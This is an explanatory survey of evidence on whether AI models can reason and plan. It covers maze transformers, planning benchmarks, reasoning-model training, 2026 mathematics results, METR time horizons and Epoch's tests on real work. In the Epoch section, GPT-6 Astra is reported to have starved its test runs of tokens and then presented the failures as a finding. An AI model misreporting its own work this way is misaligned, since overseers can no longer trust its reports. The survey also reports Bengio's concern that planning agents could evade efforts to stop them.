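Their main evidence comes from small transformers trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the search by the standard algorithm A*, and the resulting path. A* follows exact rules, so the researchers could check every record the models wrote. The models often produced a correct path after an invalid record. The researchers then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that each record described the wrong maze. Accuracy stayed high and sometimes rose, and it dipped only when the training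 data mixed correct and swapped records. Reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate without making the records valid. The length of a record was not a reliable guide to a maze's difficulty either. A model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long records for trivial mazes with no walls and still failed to solve them.

This is good evidence that an answer can be right even when the steps before it make no sense to a reader. It is weaker evidence about large reasoning models, because nobody can check their chains of thought in the same way. It also does not show that the tokens are useless, since text can carry information forward to later predictions without meaning what it appears to mean. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens play an important part in producing the answer but do not faithfully explain it.

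Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which seeing the model's steps made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. They advise checking the answer and ignoring how convincing the steps sound.

### The retest on competition problems

By mid-2025 reasoning models were better planners than their predecessors but still well behind classical planning programs. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from past competitions. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, solved 63.4 per cent, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two.

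Corrêa and colleagues got very different results in their retest (May 2026 version). They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These were much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than a thousand steps. Each model received a formal description of the problem, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt and no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per problem.

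| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of eleven problems, from a single attempt at each, is too small to prove that it is the better planner, but it does refute the claim that language models cannot plan. The prediction about names has also held up less well with each generation. With random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved about 41 per cent fewer problems, GPT-5 about 26 per cent fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6 per cent fewer.

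Gemini's results do not fit well with the objection that it may have recognised the disguised domains and drawn on its training data about them. Its chains-of-thought show that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains, for example by identifying a set of meaningless rules as Sokoban. But with random names it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains, out of 104, and seven fewer in the other four, out of 141. Kambhampati could answer that a chain-of-thought is poor evidence of what a model has recognised, and his maze experiments give that answer some support.

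Results also differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best where the same pattern of actions repeats. It solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, where several vehicles must share the work of exploring a planet, Gemini solved 16 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve about a third of the problems, and the classical planner Scorpion Maidu failed on slightly more, though only Gemini may return an invalid plan when it fails. Classical planners typically solve these problems within seconds on one processor core, while the models need clusters of specialised chips and orders of magnitude more energy. The study accepted any valid plan, but classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

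### Why other planning tests look worse

Three other recent benchmarks seem to contradict these results, but they measure different things and mostly use older or smaller models.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests plans closer to everyday life. In its travel tasks, a model has to look up trains, hotels, opening hours and prices in a database, then write an itinerary that is correct to the minute and within budget. The best model tested, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, got 35.0 per cent of the itineraries completely right, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 22.7 per cent.

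The marking scheme explains much of the low score, because a completely correct plan must pass all eight groups of common-sense checks and meet all of the traveller's own requirements. GPT-5.2 passed 88.5 per cent of the groups on average and met all the personal requirements in 83.3 per cent of cases. If these results were independent, it would get everything right about 31 per cent of the time (0.885⁸ × 0.833). A model can therefore do fairly well on each part and still score low overall. The standard is harsh, but a single mistake, such as a missed connection, can spoil a trip even if the rest of the plan is good.

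Models also have trouble gathering the information and sometimes skip a necessary search. Gemini 3 Pro solved 233 of the 360 competition problems, where the prompt contained every relevant fact, but got only 0.7 per cent of the travel plans completely right.

*SokoBench* uses puzzles that require almost no planning. Each is a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and a box in between, so the only solution is to keep walking in the same direction. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B became unreliable when this took more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest that the models miscounted the corridor's squares, which were presented as a row of typed characters. Giving GPT-5-mini a classical planner helped only modestly, because the model often described a corridor of the wrong length to the planner. This weakness has more to do with reading a map than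 with choosing between actions.

In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) asked questions that a planning program has to answer as it works, such as which actions are possible now and which can never become possible. They tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS. The strongest overall, o1-preview, was right about the effects of an action 89 per cent of the time. It correctly listed all the possible actions in only 44 per cent of cases, and correctly named an action that could never become possible in only 12 per cent.

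These scores probably understate what reasoning models can do. The researchers limited most answers to 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek V3, the model without reasoning training, on six of the eight tasks, most likely because R1 ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. GPT OSS had 4,000 tokens and still did badly on several tasks, so the limit may not explain everything. A model might also find a plan without being able to list every action it could have taken.

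### Altered questions and puzzles

Other critics have used the same basic method outside planning, changing a familiar problem slightly and seeing whether the model can still solve it.

*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Apple researchers, changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. It also added irrelevant remarks. When one problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, many models subtracted the five. Such remarks lowered o1-preview's accuracy by 17.5 percentage points. Critics of the paper replied that changing only names and numbers hardly affected the strongest models, and that chance could explain many of the smaller drops. The drops caused by irrelevant remarks are harder to dismiss, but nearly all the models tested predated reasoning training.

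In 2025, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles grew large enough, and that the models wrote shorter chains of thought as they approached that point. Alex Lawsen and others found serious faults in the tests. Some solutions were too long for the models' output limits, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the researchers marked the models wrong for not solving them. Models that failed to list every Hanoi move could write a short program that produced them, so the test partly measured execution rather than reasoning. In Monti and colleagues' tests, models wrote more, not less, as the corridors grew longer. These objections do not undermine Apple's observation that a model could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and then fail within a few moves of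 a much shorter river-crossing puzzle. The Hanoi solution is famous, so this looks like another effect of familiarity.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested people and GPT models on analogies between strings of letters, such as "abc is to abd as ijk is to what?", using a shuffled alphabet. People coped well with the change, but the GPT models did considerably worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet, and that GPT-4 could solve such problems when allowed to run code. *Embers of Autoregression*, by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, showed that a model's accuracy depends on how probable the answer is, even when the task has only one right answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden sentence was likely and 13 per cent when it was unlikely. The same group later found that o1 was much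 more accurate overall but still did better when the answer was likely. Similarly, in the planning tests, unfamiliar wording lowers newer models' scores, though by less than it lowers those of older models.

François Chollet designed his ARC tests to make every problem unfamiliar. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, leading models scored only a few per cent. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent. The following month, Chollet's foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. Leading models scored below 1 per cent at its launch. That figure predates the current generation of models and may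 be out of date, as the early ARC-AGI-2 scores were within a year.

The linguist Emily Bender calls language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without any reference to meaning. Her claim is about what the words mean to the system, so test scores, which measure how often its answers are correct, cannot settle it.

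## The case for reasoning models: training, mathematics and long tasks

Reasoning models plan far better than GPT-4 did, although they still write one token at a time. Defenders of language models attribute most of the improvement to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and say this training has gone furthest in mathematics.

### How o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it showed that the model's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. The test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with 15 questions, each answered with a whole number from 0 to 999. On the 2024 papers, GPT-4o averaged 12 per cent, while o1 averaged 74 per cent with one attempt at each question and 83 per cent with a majority vote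 over 64 attempts. OpenAI did not publish the training details.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did so in January 2025. Its experimental model R1-Zero started from a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and went straight to reinforcement learning without first imitating good answers. The loop works like this:

1. The training program poses a problem with a known answer and tells the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers.
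2. The model writes a group of different attempts, say eight.
3. A simple program rewards each attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format. Nothing scores the reasoning, as *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) notes in its account of the method.
4. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.
5. It adjusts the network so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable, then moves on to other problems.

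For attempt i with reward rᵢ, the comparison in step 4 is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

where std is the standard deviation within the group and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight attempts are right, and we ignore the format reward, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes two weaknesses of this rule. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, whether it belongs to a good step or a blunder. And if all eight attempts are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

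This crude loop raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model's chains-of-thought grew much longer, and it increasingly stopped to check a result, rejected it and tried another approach, although nobody had given it examples of this. An attempt that contains a mistake and then repairs it earns the full reward, so the training favours recovery, which LeCun's formula leaves out. Zichen Liu and colleagues later found that DeepSeek's base model sometimes wrote such self-corrections before any reinforcement learning.

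The AIME is now too easy to separate the best models, but the method is used well beyond it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other signals that can replace a known answer, including the share of software tests a program passes, the validity of a proof and a simulator's score.

### Does the training add ability?

Liu's finding raises the possibility that reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model could already do. Researchers investigate this by giving both models many attempts. The measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

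pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem in one of every 500 attempts on average will almost always seem unable to solve it when tested once. Over 1,000 attempts, it has about an 86 per cent chance of solving it at least once.

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at picking solutions the base model could already produce, and had eliminated some rarer ones. A weak model can score well at high k by guessing, since a thousand random guesses would include the answer to an AIME question about 63 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore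 read the chains-of-thought behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, and found at least one valid solution for most of them.

Researchers at NVIDIA replied in May 2025 with *ProRL*, which attributed the earlier results to training that was too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including many logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains at high k were largest where the starting model had been weakest, and small on mathematics that it already did well. However, the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, so this was not a clean comparison with a model trained only to predict text.

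By 2026 the argument had moved to how training could get past the limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that the standard training loop has no good way to do this, because the model always fails the problems that most need a new method, and those failures give no signal to learn from. It argues that a curriculum, which introduces problems in a planned order, can help. Practice on easier, related problems may raise the success rate on a hard problem from practically zero to a few per cent, which gives the standard loop some successes to reward.

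The dispute over whether training adds new steps or only makes existing ones more likely matters less for reliability than it first seems to, because making good steps more likely is enough to create an ability to do long work. Suppose that a proof needs ten steps and that the base model finds each of them one time in ten. It will write the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts, which is too rarely to be practical. If training raises each step to nine times in ten, the model will succeed in about 35 per cent of attempts, even though the base model could already produce every step.

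### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, reported that OpenAI took down three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check.

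This is overwhelming evidence of ability but more mixed evidence of reliability, and the result depends on which of the three meanings of "reliably" is used. By average score, the model made headway on about one problem in eleven, which is remarkable for research mathematics but would be very low for routine calculation. Someone relying on the model needs to know whether a finished proof is right. Only three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, which is encouraging, but a day is not long for people to read so many papers, and a sign error is easy to miss. Correctness is hardly in question for the papers with checkable code. Most computer-checked proofs today are in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program verifies every step, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. The other 400 or so manuscripts still need human readers to check the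 proofs themselves.

In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. If each line had a fixed chance of containing an irreparable error, that chance would have to be below one in 25 million for the proof to be more likely right than wrong. No language model is that accurate, but Lean rejects any line that does not follow and the model can try another, so mistakes do not accumulate.

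Gary Marcus interpreted these successes differently in a Substack post on 22 November. He credited the human guidance, the symbolic checker, and the fact that work in mathematics can be checked. On this view, the successes came from a language model with outside help, much like Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo, and are little evidence of what the model can do alone.

Defenders reply that the model still had to find the steps. Lean only checks the steps it is given, and there are far too many possible steps to find a proof by trial and error. Human guidance is also a weaker explanation for OpenAI's manuscripts than for the Riemann hypothesis, since the model received only one prompt for most of the problems in the manuscripts. Marcus's point about the field is much harder to answer, because even proving a series of famous theorems would not show how well the same models perform when nothing can verify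 their work.

Others ask whether a proof that nobody understands counts as mathematical reasoning. A person reading one line a second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to read the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The question is older than language models. After Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to check the many cases of the four-colour theorem, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting their proof changed what "proof" meant, because no mathematician could read and check all of it and trust in it rested partly on something like an experiment. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, not just know that it is. By his standard, a proof too long to read leaves most of the work undone. But the strict definition in the AAAI survey requires reasoning to guarantee correct conclusions,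 and a Lean proof meets it perfectly whether or not anybody understands the argument.

### How METR measures long tasks

Software offers a view of longer and messier work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators explain that they pay skilled professionals to do each task against the clock, run the model on the same tasks several times, and fit a curve:

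P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can keep working, and models usually finish much faster than people do. The professionals start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task takes two hours for a new hire, not for someone who knows the project.

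GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and its evaluators consider measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also reports that the suite had 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

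On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's earlier plot showed the length of task that models could manage doubling every four months, and the update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The update included much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because success is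 ill-defined or, as with choosing a research direction, takes a long time to show.

Cotra doubts that the horizon will mean much once it reaches several weeks, because long projects tend to be collections of shorter ones. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size. She expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who cannot see the whole might take two months. People did this kind of planning for MAKER.

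Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, sees better planning as both an achievement and a danger, because an agent that can plan far ahead could pursue goals its makers did not intend and work around their attempts to stop it. He has used METR's plot to argue for slowing AI development.

### What the 80 per cent horizon says about errors

METR also reports the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, which provides another test of the claim that errors accumulate. Suppose, as the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025, that an agent has a constant chance λ of a fatal mistake for each hour of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then e^(−λt), the continuous version of LeCun's formula. The length at which it succeeds with probability p is −ln(p)/λ, so the ratio of the two horizons does not depend on λ:

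t₈₀ / t₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

*tdko's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user tdo (2025), reports an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which is 0.18 times its 50 per cent horizon. A constant error rate would have predicted 44 minutes. For Opus 4.6, figures in a later analysis by METR imply an 80 per cent horizon of a little over one hour, about a tenth of its 50 per cent horizon, whereas a constant error rate would predict nearly four hours.

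Success therefore falls off more gradually with length than a constant error rate implies. Agents may make fewer fatal mistakes per hour on long tasks, perhaps because they recover from mistakes, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. If, at every length, half the tasks are ones where the model's success rate halves with every ten hours of task length, and the other half are ones where it halves with every thirty minutes, each kind alone gives a ratio of 0.32. Together they give a 50 per cent horizon of about 97 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 20, a ratio of 0.21.

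METR's own data suggest that difficulty varies widely between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would succeed in all six runs on only about one task in 64. Much of what looks like unreliability is therefore a stable difference between tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. Users who can tell the two apart beforehand can get more reliable results.

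The 80 per cent figures are also less reliable than the 50 per cent ones. METR (2026) acknowledges that its curve has too few parameters to estimate the two separately, so occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the whole curve. When METR's analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change had only improved its results.

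Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the assumption behind METR's curve that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without that assumption, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, likewise found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

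### Work that no program can mark

METR's original tasks, unlike most jobs, have answers that a program can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. For the best models of September 2026, Naam extrapolates an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap is hard to interpret, because if more than a fifth of what employees ask for is impossible or too vague, even a perfect worker would have an 80 per cent horizon close to zero.

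The research group Epoch AI avoided this difficulty by testing models on tasks its own employees regularly do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marking the results as it would mark a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and there was no checker to catch the mistake. Human researchers have made much the same mistake, as the dispute over Apple's puzzles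 showed.

Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of them met the standard for an employee. However, the range of work that models can do is growing. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

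The Remote Labor Index shows faster progress on work of this kind. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues built it in 2025 from 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects, and most failures were poor or incomplete work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. This is the defenders' best evidence that the gains extend beyond work that a program can check, although Fable 5.2 still falls short on most of the projects.
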